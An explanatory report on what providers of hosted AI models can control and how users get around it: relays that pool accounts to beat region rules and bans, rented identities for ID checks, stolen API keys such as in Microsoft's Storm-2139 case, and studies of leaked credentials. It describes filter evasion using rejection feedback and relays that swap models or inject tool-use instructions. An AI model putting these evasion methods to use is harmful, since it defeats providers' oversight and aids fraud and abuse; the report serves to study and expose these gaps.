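# How users get around restrictions on hosted AI models, what misuse providers miss, and how far central control reaches

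## What does hosting a model let its provider control?

A hosted model is an artificial intelligence model that runs on its provider's computers, or on those of a cloud company that works with the provider. People use it through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's permission. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file. They send text and get text back, on the provider's conditions. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models.

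A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and every request to it passes through them. People therefore commonly expect the provider to decide who uses the model, notice misuse and stop it.

### The path of a request

People who use the app sign in to an account, while programs that call the model send an API (application programming interface) key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The provider's servers check that the account is in good standing and within its quota. A safety classifier, a separate model that looks for forbidden requests, may then check the text and block it. If the request passes, the main model answers or refuses, since developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A classifier may also check the answer before it reaches the user. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists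 much the same layers: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and "offline detection", meaning a search for misuse after the traffic has passed.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing harmful AI agents to the people who run them, gives a simplified description of what a model's provider knows. For each call, the provider has only the input, the output, the time, a session identifier and the account, and the paper assumes that it keeps logs of these. An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions such as sending messages or running code. The provider doesn't see those actions, the tools used to take them, or what the customer did to a text before sending it.

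People often use a hosted model through another company's product. A homework app, for example, may send its pupils' questions to Claude under the app maker's own API key. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer, here the app maker, responsible for all activity under its account, but that doesn't tell Anthropic who the pupils are.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without going through the provider. They need no account, the provider keeps no log of their use, and a classifier runs only if they choose to run one. Refusals trained into the model remain, but the holder can remove them by retraining it.

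### Five points of control

The provider can step in at five points along the path. Its rules for these points are in its contract terms and its usage policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the service.

A provider that hosts a model can decide who may open an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18 and limit use of the service to a list of supported countries. A region restriction is a rule that shuts out users or owners in unlisted countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended Anthropic's restriction to cover ownership as well as location. A firm may not use Claude, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. To apply that rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers, which it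 can't learn from their internet addresses.

A provider can limit what an account can do. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted security professionals abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, the program has had three tiers since October 2026, and holders of free accounts cannot join. A provider can also limit whom an account serves. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require OpenAI's prior approval for any service that lets third parties reach its models directly. An unapproved relay, a server that pools accounts and passes many customers' requests to the provider, breaks that rule.

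The third point of control is the individual request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from creating or distributing malicious code. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to a tracker's summary, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Classifiers enforce part of the policy as each request arrives. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, they block ransomware development and mass data theft by default because such work almost never has a defensive purpose.

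Dual-use work, which can serve good or bad ends, is harder to classify. The same policy lets a customer look for weaknesses in a computer system if its owner has agreed. An authorised tester and an attacker may send identical requests, and the conversation does not show whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore decides some of these cases by vetting the account rather than reading the request. It also states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy.

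Fourth, the provider can review stored traffic after the fact for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as several accounts working together. If something looks wrong, it can ask the customer about it. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. The provider has little to review where a customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store requests and answers. It also can review only the traffic on its own platform. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the hostile activity it finds is seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model.

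Finally, the provider can cut off access. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn a user or to slow, suspend or close their account. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may also suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's own users is breaking the rules. On paper, one pupil's misuse could get the whole homework app suspended. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake. A ban applies to an account rather than a person, so Anthropic's policy separately forbids banned users from returning under another account, though Anthropic can enforce this only if it recognises them.

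### The early case for central operation

OpenAI used this arrangement in June 2020, when it released its language model GPT-3 only through an API. A year earlier it had released GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write convincing fake news. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its own machines. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large and costly to run that few outside big companies could have used the files. And an API let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing access, which nobody can do once a model is published. Only the third reason depends on the risk of misuse.

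OpenAI at first limited its API to approved customers in a private test. It reviewed every application built on the API before it went live, asking who the end users were, how open-ended the product was and what its maker would do about misuse. It also promised to end access for harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned the practice into a general argument in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model is both information, because people can copy and inspect the file, and a tool, because people can use it. A developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file.

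He argues against the alternative of publishing some of the information and holding back the rest. He thinks this works for facts, such as a patient's medical data, but works badly for know-how, because no amount of disclosure lets a user achieve the good ends without the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who could not replace the code could not generate text, but some found a substitute online and had full use of the model. The owner of published information also cannot take it back or stop recipients from passing it on.

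Shevlane argues that a developer who hosts a model needs two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Hosting has its greatest advantage in these procedures, because the developer can watch for breaches and change the rules over time. The second kind of control keeps users from modifying or reproducing the model. Without it, use controls are worth little, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

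One objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in AI companies, which also have a commercial interest in whom they serve. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that open release distributes less power than people suppose, because it lets each user use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. Similarly, if everyone could buy handcuffs, he argues, the police would still hold the power to arrest. This is a fair answer to the claim that publishing weights makes people equal, but it is less reassuring about the power companies hold in the meantime. Shevlane acknowledges this when he calls for a wider framework of governance, which did not yet exist.

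His chapter bases its argument on how hosted systems work and on a few early examples, chiefly GPT-3 in its period of strict vetting, and does not measure how much misuse a provider catches. The vetting did not last. According to the changelog in OpenAI's policies, developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022. In November 2022 OpenAI also stopped asking them to register their applications, and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Much of the burden thus moved from the first two points of control to the fourth, from vetting customers to monitoring their use. OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse*, which looked back on two years of the API, that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. By 2026 some vetting had returned, including for intermediaries and advanced security work.

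### Three assumptions

The case for central operation depends on three conditions. First, the provider must know who is using the model. This fails when someone other than the registered account holder is using it. Second, the provider must be able to see what users do. This fails when it keeps no records it can read, when the harmful actions happen elsewhere, or when someone splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. Third, the model and its abilities must stay with the provider. This fails when someone takes the weights or uses distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers until it acquires some of the same abilities.

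Shevlane expected problems with the last of these. He recommended strong defences against theft, and limits on queries to make the model harder to copy through its interface. He wrote less about the other two, perhaps because OpenAI was then approving customers one by one.

The five points of control depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Account rules and bans depend on how well the provider can identify its users. Classifiers and later review depend on what the provider can see. All five depend on the model staying on the provider's machines, since none of them affects a copy running on someone else's.

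### Breach of terms, crime and harm

Reports of "misuse" often fail to distinguish between breaking a provider's terms, breaking the law, and causing harm. Suppose a programmer in a country that Anthropic does not support gets a Claude account and uses it to fix the layout of a shopping site. He has broken the terms, but he has probably committed no crime unless sanctions or some other law applies to him. It is also hard to identify anyone he has harmed, though Anthropic would answer that its region rules guard against larger dangers than this.

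Each company writes its own terms of use, so the rules differ between providers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had rules against sexually explicit content; the comparison lists no such general rule for OpenAI or for xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. A legal story for adults could therefore breach one provider's terms and not another's. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a specific rule against developing weapons, but all five banned illegal activity in general, so the lack of a specific rule does not mean that an activity is allowed. Most crimes committed with a model will also breach the provider's terms, though a breach of the terms is not always a crime.

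Breaking a provider's rules can sometimes do good. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tests its models uninvited and reports a dangerous flaw has broken the rules. Davidson and colleagues found that vague wording leaves researchers unsure whether legitimate work is allowed, particularly in security research and psychological studies.

Harm can also occur without ill intent. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. Each of the agent's calls to the model may have looked ordinary to the provider. When a provider announces how many accounts it has closed, it is counting the breaches it noticed, which may include the programmer and his shopping site but not the price monitor.

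## How do people who are barred from a model get to use it?

Suppose the programmer with the shopping site lives in Shenzhen. He could try to open a Claude account himself, using a virtual private network (VPN) that makes his connection appear to come from another country. He would still need a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card, and Anthropic might ask him for a photo ID and a selfie. It is easier to pay someone who has already solved these problems. He can buy or rent an account in another person's name, or pay a relay and have no Anthropic account.

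### How a relay hides its users

People barred from a model can reach it through a relay, which runs a server in a country that the provider supports. Each customer gets a key to the relay instead of one from the provider, and the relay forwards each request through one of its pooled accounts. Zilan Qian (2026) of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that customers in China pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and need neither a VPN nor a foreign card. Legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter also forward requests, but under agreements with the providers.

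Most of a provider's rules treat each account as one person. A relay might have 50 accounts and 500 customers, for example. The region restriction fails because the provider sees the relay's location, not the customers'. Usage limits cap each account, but a customer who reaches the limit on one can switch to another. If the provider bans an account because a customer broke the rules, that customer can continue through the other 49. Each account's log also mixes requests from many customers, so the provider has no single person's habits to recognise.

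Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, looked for this kind of switching in published code. They searched GitHub for software that turns the free access AI companies offer, such as trials and sign-up credits, into a separate API. They found 513 such projects drawing on 64 AI services, and traced 1,588 routes through the code from a customer's request to an AI service and back. On 304 of these routes (19.1%), the software selected or rotated accounts, so each request can pass the provider's checks even though the total exceeds what one person may use. This requires someone to give the software several accounts, and the team did not measure how many operators do so.

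One project that Hou and colleagues traced uses the free access that ChatGPT's website gives to visitors who haven't signed in, so there is no account to ban. They also cite a report that someone had used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot to write code. The model's supplier would have seen only traffic from Chipotle.

Closing a relay's accounts doesn't end the trade, because several separate businesses share the work. According to Qian, account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide the phone numbers and payment cards needed to register. Relay operators turn these into a service, which resellers sell in small portions. Few people do more than one or two of these jobs. The suppliers and customers remain after a ban, and Qian writes that a new relay can be running within hours. Some of her evidence comes from informal conversations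 and Chinese developers' public statements, so it shows how the trade works more reliably than how big it is.

### How large the trade is

The security company Team Cymru tried to count relays from the outside and confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, according to Help Net Security's September 2026 report, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*. The count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a provider can't stop the relays by blocking a few hosting companies.

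These are counts of servers, and the number of businesses could be much smaller or somewhat larger. Two related programs ran on 99.5% of the first 10,867 relays (calculated from Team Cymru's figures). That may partly reflect which software the scan could recognise, in which case relays built on other software are missing from the count. But some of the counted servers may have only one user. Qian mentions developers in China who built their own relays because they didn't trust the commercial ones with their data.

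Team Cymru also examined the traffic of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay. They uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, and these uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru said the high volume could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, but it could not read the prompts or the answers. Ordinary programming might look similar, because a coding tool often sends whole files and the earlier conversation along with each question. The traffic is good evidence that people in China use these relays, but it can't show what they use them for.

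Of the 513 GitHub projects, 477 dated from 2026, and almost half of the total appeared between August and October. But most of the 513 are probably little used. The median project had a single star, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them, while ten projects had 89% of all the stars. Hou and colleagues could follow 199 projects for three full months after the month in which they appeared, and 110 of those had no further changes.

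The same study indicates that relays evidently exist partly to provide free use, and not only because American companies shut out Chinese users. The projects drew most often on DeepSeek's website, with 105 projects, ahead of Google's Gemini with 86, Alibaba's Qwen with 57 and ChatGPT with 37. DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese, and users in China can reach them without a relay. Of the 62 services whose terms the team could obtain, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or sharing an account.

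Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). It also reported that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. Customers rushing to try the new models would explain the increase, but Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says its data cannot confirm the cause.

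Some sellers make little effort to hide. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District were selling Chinese customers access to Claude and other models. That count comes from a single occupant of the building.

### What people buy, and why

American models were already being sold openly in China in 2025. Zilan Qian, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, also written for ChinaTalk, found them on Taobao, the country's largest e-commerce site. The most popular seller of Claude had more than 50,000 transactions. Judging by the reviews, many buyers were computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through their courses. Many sellers had spent years topping up customers' video-game accounts and unlocking services unavailable in their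 region, and they used the same skills to sell AI.

China's government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT. People selling access to ChatGPT disguised their listings, for a while as books about it, while buyers could find Claude with an ordinary search. Running a relay without registering it as an AI service is illegal in China, but Qian judged in 2026 that the government wasn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. Providers therefore have to enforce their region restrictions without much help from the Chinese government.

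Prices depend on what the customer gets. On one list from 2025, an official Claude Pro account cost 199 yuan (about $27) a month when Anthropic charged $20. Access to the same service through a website that needed no VPN cost 65 yuan (about $9). Relays, which let customers connect their own software, were cheaper still. They sold tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill usage) at 70–90% below the official price, and still did in May 2026. A common rate was one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens.

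A relay can sell below the official price because its operator pays less too. Qian lists free sign-up credits, other people's unused allowances, and discounts meant for companies and universities as sources of the savings. Operators also split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, since heavy use costs far less on a subscription than when billed by the token. Some accounts come from stolen payment cards, though she could not establish how many. Operators may also cover the rest of the discount at the customer's expense, she says, by swapping models or selling data.

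In December 2026, after Anthropic had tightened its checks, the Hong Kong technology journalist Francis Cheng reported in ChinaTalk that one online shop was renting out Claude Pro accounts for $80 a month and accounts on the larger Max plan for $180. The Pro price is four times the $20 Anthropic charged in 2025. Prices vary between shops, so this doesn't prove a trend, but it fits Qian's argument that each new control makes access more expensive and creates paid work for people who can get around it.

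One of the buyers Cheng interviewed is Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image generator with four employees. He told Cheng, "I'm here to make money," and he judges a model by how often he has to step in and help. At one time, an OpenAI model failed to solve about five of his problems a week, while Claude failed to solve one. He needs the allowance of six or seven Max accounts for his work, and he estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. For a while, he bought a new account whenever he lost one.

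Liu has broken Anthropic's region rule many times, and nothing in his account suggests that he used Claude for anything worse than building his product. The same relays would work equally well for someone with worse aims. Qian gives the example of a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon and doesn't want anyone to trace the request.

Large companies had simpler routes for a time. In 2025 Anthropic still let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in supported countries use Claude, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service kept supplying OpenAI's models to business customers through data centres outside China. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 closed the subsidiary route on paper.

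### Renting a name and a face

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Barred users can't pass this check with a false address, but they can have someone else pass it for them. Qian had heard that agents were travelling to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for this. Seven months later Cheng documented the business in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude.

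A group of sellers advertised their work on Chinese social media with a video of a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle trip to "pick up" accounts. Cheng matched one shot to a river bend in East Java and traced a photograph to a restaurant on Sumatra. Other recruiters worked online. A 24-year-old woman answered an offer on X and opened an account with an email address and a payment card that the brokers supplied. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about one dollar), which she said was 3% of her monthly income. A university student recruited about 20 others. Each finished job paid 50,000 rupiah (about three dollars). The recruit received 30,000 and the student kept 20,000. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

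The brokers drew on a workforce that already existed when Anthropic introduced its identity check. Cryptocurrency exchanges have required such checks for years, and Cheng found offers from 2024 in Indonesian Facebook groups that paid 25,000 to 30,000 rupiah for passing one. A broker who had arranged checks for crypto customers told him that mostly the same people overseas now did the work for Claude. A seller wrote that his recruits came from a village that had done such work for an exchange the year before.

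The one to three dollars that people receive for having their faces scanned may not be worth the risk. Qian warns that whoever holds their documents and face scans can reuse them, for instance to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the person pictured would face the legal trouble. She gives no case in which this has happened to someone recruited for Claude.

### What a ban costs the buyer

A ban deters someone if losing the account costs more than the account is worth to them. The shop that rented Max accounts for $180 a month also charged a one-time $20 for the identity check. The sums that follow are rough calculations from these December 2026 prices. They assume that the customer pays a month in advance and gets no refund.

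A customer banned halfway through the month loses $90 of unused subscription and pays $20 for a new identity, a total of $110. If the ban comes right after the identity check, which one seller warned could happen, he loses the full $200. The identity is a small part of either total, and other sellers advertised checks from 65 yuan, about $10. Even if the price of an identity doubled to $40, a replacement account would cost $220 instead of $200.

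The seller could also absorb higher costs. The student's jobs paid 50,000 rupiah in total, about $3, while the shop charged $20. Cheng doesn't establish that her recruits supplied that shop, but if its costs are similar, it could pay recruits several times as much without raising its price.

Liu, who has seven accounts, says some of the problems he faces would defeat a programmer who earns 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) a month. That salary can serve as a generous estimate of what Claude is worth to him each month. At $200 per new account, he would have to buy 37 or 38 accounts a month to spend that much, which would mean losing all seven to bans about every five or six days. The nearly 20 accounts he has actually lost would have cost at most $4,000 at that price, even if each had failed on its first day.

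Relays make bans a weaker deterrent. If 20 customers share a $200 account, a ban costs each of them $10 at most, and they may not notice it because the relay moves them to another account. The operator absorbs the loss and can treat it as a running cost, as a shop does with theft.

So closing one account is not enough to enforce a ban. The provider can ban an account early, before the buyer gets much use from the subscription he paid for. It can ban a relay's whole pool of accounts at once, if it can work out which accounts belong together. Or it can ban the same person's next account, which is difficult to identify when it was opened with an Indonesian student's name and face. Better identity checks might help with this, but they also burden honest customers.

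The estimate of $7,500 also leaves out competition from other models, which Liu could still use if he lost Claude. In November 2026 he added three Gemini accounts after Google's newest model found the cause of a fault that Claude had failed to diagnose. He told Cheng that if he lost another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead. To deter a buyer in his position, a ban needs to outweigh only Claude's advantage over the next best model, which may be small. Anthropic would then have one less unauthorised customer, but Liu may end up breaking Google's rules instead, since Google did not offer Gemini's API in China either when Qian surveyed the market in 2025.

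### What the relay's customers risk

A relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so its operator can read everything that customers send and receive, which for a programmer may include company code. According to Help Net Security, the most widely used relay program has a feature for auditing prompts. Qian reports a belief among Chinese developers that some operators profit mainly from selling these records, since long exchanges with a coding model are useful for distillation. She could not verify that operators do this systematically, or find out who the buyers would be. Collections of Claude's outputs with no clear origin circulate online, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

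Rented accounts carry a similar risk. The shop in Cheng's report let customers share an account with the person who had registered it, so a stranger may be able to read the customers' conversations. Some buyers get nothing for their money. Macheng Shen, an AI researcher with a doctorate from MIT, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude account and never managed to sign in.

Customers also can't see which model answers them. An operator who charges for Claude Opus could send the question to a cheaper model and relabel the reply. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model could answer but cheaper ones often got wrong, and sent each question five times to each relay and to the official API. Seven of the ten relays that charged less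 than the official price differed measurably in accuracy from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

Cheap relays look worse in this comparison, but the sample is too small to settle whether they are. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not choose the services at random. Six of the nine relays failed again when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Wrong answers alone don't prove that a relay swapped models, since extra instructions or different settings can also make a model do worse. A relay can also swap models and still pass. In a simulation where a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra came from the cheaper GPT-6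 Luna, the test detected the swap only 4% of the time.

The audit also covered a different part of the market from the ChinaTalk reports. Wu and colleagues accepted only relays with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, and they sent all their requests from the United States. The evidence on relays that Chinese customers use is mostly anecdotal. Developers complain that models seem "dumbed-down" on hard tasks, but they cannot prove it. Qian also cites research from CISPA, a German centre for information security, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against 84% for the official version. She describes the study as an audit of 17 relays, but according to Wu and colleagues, it identified 17 services and tested only three for quality and identity.

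Billing was another problem. The official API counted 36 input tokens for one question to GPT-6 Astra, while three relays reported more than 4,400 for the same question. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the question, or they may have changed the count. Wu and colleagues could check the account balances at one of the three, and it charged for the extra tokens, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill.

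Four relays returned instructions to use a software tool even though the request had forbidden tool use. The researchers did not run these instructions, but an agent that followed one could take an action its owner had ruled out. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless questions about code and software installation. This is only partly reassuring, because the test did not include sending passwords or letting an agent run commands, and an operator who wanted to attack customers could wait for one who did either.

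One relay cut off three of Wu and colleagues' keys, each time after a safety refusal. They don't know why, but a relay has a commercial interest in dropping customers who might get its accounts banned. A provider's bans may therefore still put some pressure on users, because the relay's operator can see which customer sent a request and cut that customer off.

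## What changes when misuse runs through a stolen account?

A relay's operator has to open or buy the accounts he shares out. A thief can skip this step by copying an existing customer's API key. Unlike the programmer in Shenzhen, who spends his own money, a thief with the homework app maker's key can send Claude his own requests and Anthropic will charge the app maker for them.

### What comes with the key

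Even a perfect identity check at sign-up wouldn't stop someone who uses an app maker's stolen key, because the thief never opens an account. The app maker has already proved its identity, operates in a supported country and pays its bills. The provider's servers check the key but can't identify who is sending it. Identity checks might also make stolen keys more attractive, because they make false accounts harder to open.

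The thief also gets the customer's permissions. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, accepts only customers who meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys, Azure normally filters requests and answers and stores them for up to 30 days to look for abuse. But Microsoft lets some approved customers control the filters and others turn off the abuse monitoring. A thief with one of those customers' keys would presumably get the same privileges, though Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened in its case.

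A provider may watch a new account closely, but it has less reason to distrust an established customer with a good record, which can help a thief who takes over that customer's account. But the record also shows what the customer's normal use looks like. If an app that explains fractions starts writing code to break into websites, the provider can see the change. A new false account has no past use to compare against. The comparison is less useful when the customer's own users ask about many different subjects.

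A ban deters a thief less than it deters someone who rents an account, because the thief may have paid nothing for the key. If Anthropic closed the app maker's account, it would punish the victim and cut off the pupils. The better response is to cancel the stolen key and give the app maker a new one, but the thief can then look for another victim.

### The group Microsoft calls Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service. After investigating, it concluded that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, had stolen the keys. The account that follows is Microsoft's, and its claims against the defendants are allegations, not court findings.

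Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels, and users who made images with it. A user typed a description into a simple program, which sent it to a relay, and the relay passed it to Azure with a stolen key. Users didn't need to find a key or write any code. They made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The keys belonged to several companies, and the network used up credit those companies had paid for. Microsoft also alleges that one defendant built a version of the relay for what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

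Azure's filters still applied to requests made with stolen keys. The group's program reported when Azure had rejected a request, and Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get around the filters. Three of the users Microsoft traced apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so they may only have wanted to use a paid service at someone else's expense.

Microsoft has given two accounts of where the keys came from. In January 2025, Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. Seven weeks later, Microsoft told the court that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data. Public exposure may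 therefore explain only some of the thefts.

The misuse continued for weeks after Microsoft discovered it. Microsoft dates the misuse from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, and says it would have gone on longer if the company hadn't cancelled and replaced the customers' credentials. One likely reason for the delay is that the group had keys from several customers, so cancelling one key would not have stopped the misuse.

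Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Masada expected the site to provide evidence of who ran the operation and how they made money. After the court papers became public in January, members began accusing each other on channels Microsoft was monitoring. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one sender claimed, without proof, that a relay had more than 3,500 users.

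In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its civil claims against another person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating any criminal case.

It is hard to tell how much else the lawsuit achieved. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft claims to have cut off the group's revenue in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026. The same list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of two other groups, but no arrest or sentence for anyone in Storm-2139. Early on, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lawsuit "a positive move" but wasn't sure it would matter in the end. Microsoft told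 the court that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more credentials.

### Three weeks on another company's key

A filter can recognise the kind of images in Microsoft's case, but a stolen key can also be used for work that looks more like ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several related criminal groups that used Claude to break into companies. Anthropic suspects that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays.

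During several of these break-ins, the attackers stole a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software suppliers. For about three weeks, they used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity service and continue an attack on a nonprofit organisation. One of them also worked on his own online shop for stolen payment-card data, a site disguised as a French police website.

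The thieves took the key from a supplier, so the company that owned it may have guarded it well. The account would also have been in that company's name, so an investigator who traced the attack on the retail chain to Claude and asked Anthropic whose account had sent the requests would have found another victim.

Three weeks is a long time compared with how fast these attackers can work. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in the report, but it did not prevent the attack on the retail chain.

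The same people also searched for keys on a large scale. One operator used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Software sorted the working ones into more than 100 types and sent them to a chat group. This search and a second one for GitHub credentials gave him access to most of the companies he is known to have breached.

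### How often developers expose their keys

A developer whose app uses a hosted model can keep the key safe on their own server, which receives the user's question, adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. If the key is stored in the phone app instead, anyone who inspects the app or its traffic can copy it.

*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied credential leaks in iPhone apps by intercepting traffic between the apps, their developers' servers and AI providers. According to CyberInsider's *Hundreds of iPhone apps found leaking OpenAI Gemini credentials*, 282 of the 444 apps tested (64%) exposed credentials or another way of reaching a model. The researchers classed 146 of these (33% of all the apps) as fully exploitable.

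Cyber Security News reports that 54 apps sent a provider's key in plain text. Another 92 correctly sent requests through the developer's server, but that server did not check who sent them. Together these make 146, so they are probably the apps that the researchers called fully exploitable. With the 92, an intruder doesn't need to steal a key, because the developer's server adds it to the requests he sends. Replacing the key would not keep him out, because the server would add the new one too.

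Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* quotes the researchers as saying that key leakage affects 26% of the apps, which is lower than both the 64% and the 33%. This figure may come from an earlier stage of the work, since Gao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 25.6% in a conference poster. The 54 apps (12% of the sample) that sent a provider's key in plain text are the clearest cases.

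Keys also leak from places where developers share AI software. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps on platforms such as Hugging Face, found that 4,846 apps leaked 3,418 different credentials. Several apps can leak the same credential. For example, one developer published three apps containing the same OpenAI key. Many of the credentials were unrelated to hosted models, and the most common type was private encryption keys, with 662 cases. But 138 apps recorded sensitive credentials that users had entered, including OpenAI keys, so a customer can expose a key by typing it into someone else's app.

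*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills sampled from 170,226 on one marketplace. Skills are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. Of the leaked credentials, 89.6% were immediately usable. Developers often copy one another's skills, so a key can survive in the copies after the skill's author deletes it from the original. The key's owner has to cancel it to make it useless.

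Other counts are weaker evidence. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained 572 strings that looked like API keys, but a string can have the right format without being a working key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) similarly cautions that the totals security companies publish depend on what their scanners look for and whether they count duplicates. It also cites Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets in public GitHub projects still worked long after developers had posted them. Thieves thus appear to have many keys to choose from, but none of these studies measures how many they use.

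### Who can notice, and who pays

The customer is best placed to identify requests it didn't make, because it knows which ones its own software sent. It may first notice the theft on its bill. An extra $100 would triple a monthly bill of $50, but if the homework app normally costs its maker $3,000 a month, the increase could pass for a busy week before exams. A customer can catch smaller amounts by comparing its own records with the provider's, but it has to think of checking.

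The provider sees the thief's requests. Microsoft says that on Azure, classifiers flag harmful content, software looks for repeated abuse, and employees review what the software flags. If they confirm a problem, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. This could reveal a theft, because the customer can tell Microsoft that it didn't send the flagged requests. But the classifiers may not flag anything if the thief's requests look like normal programming.

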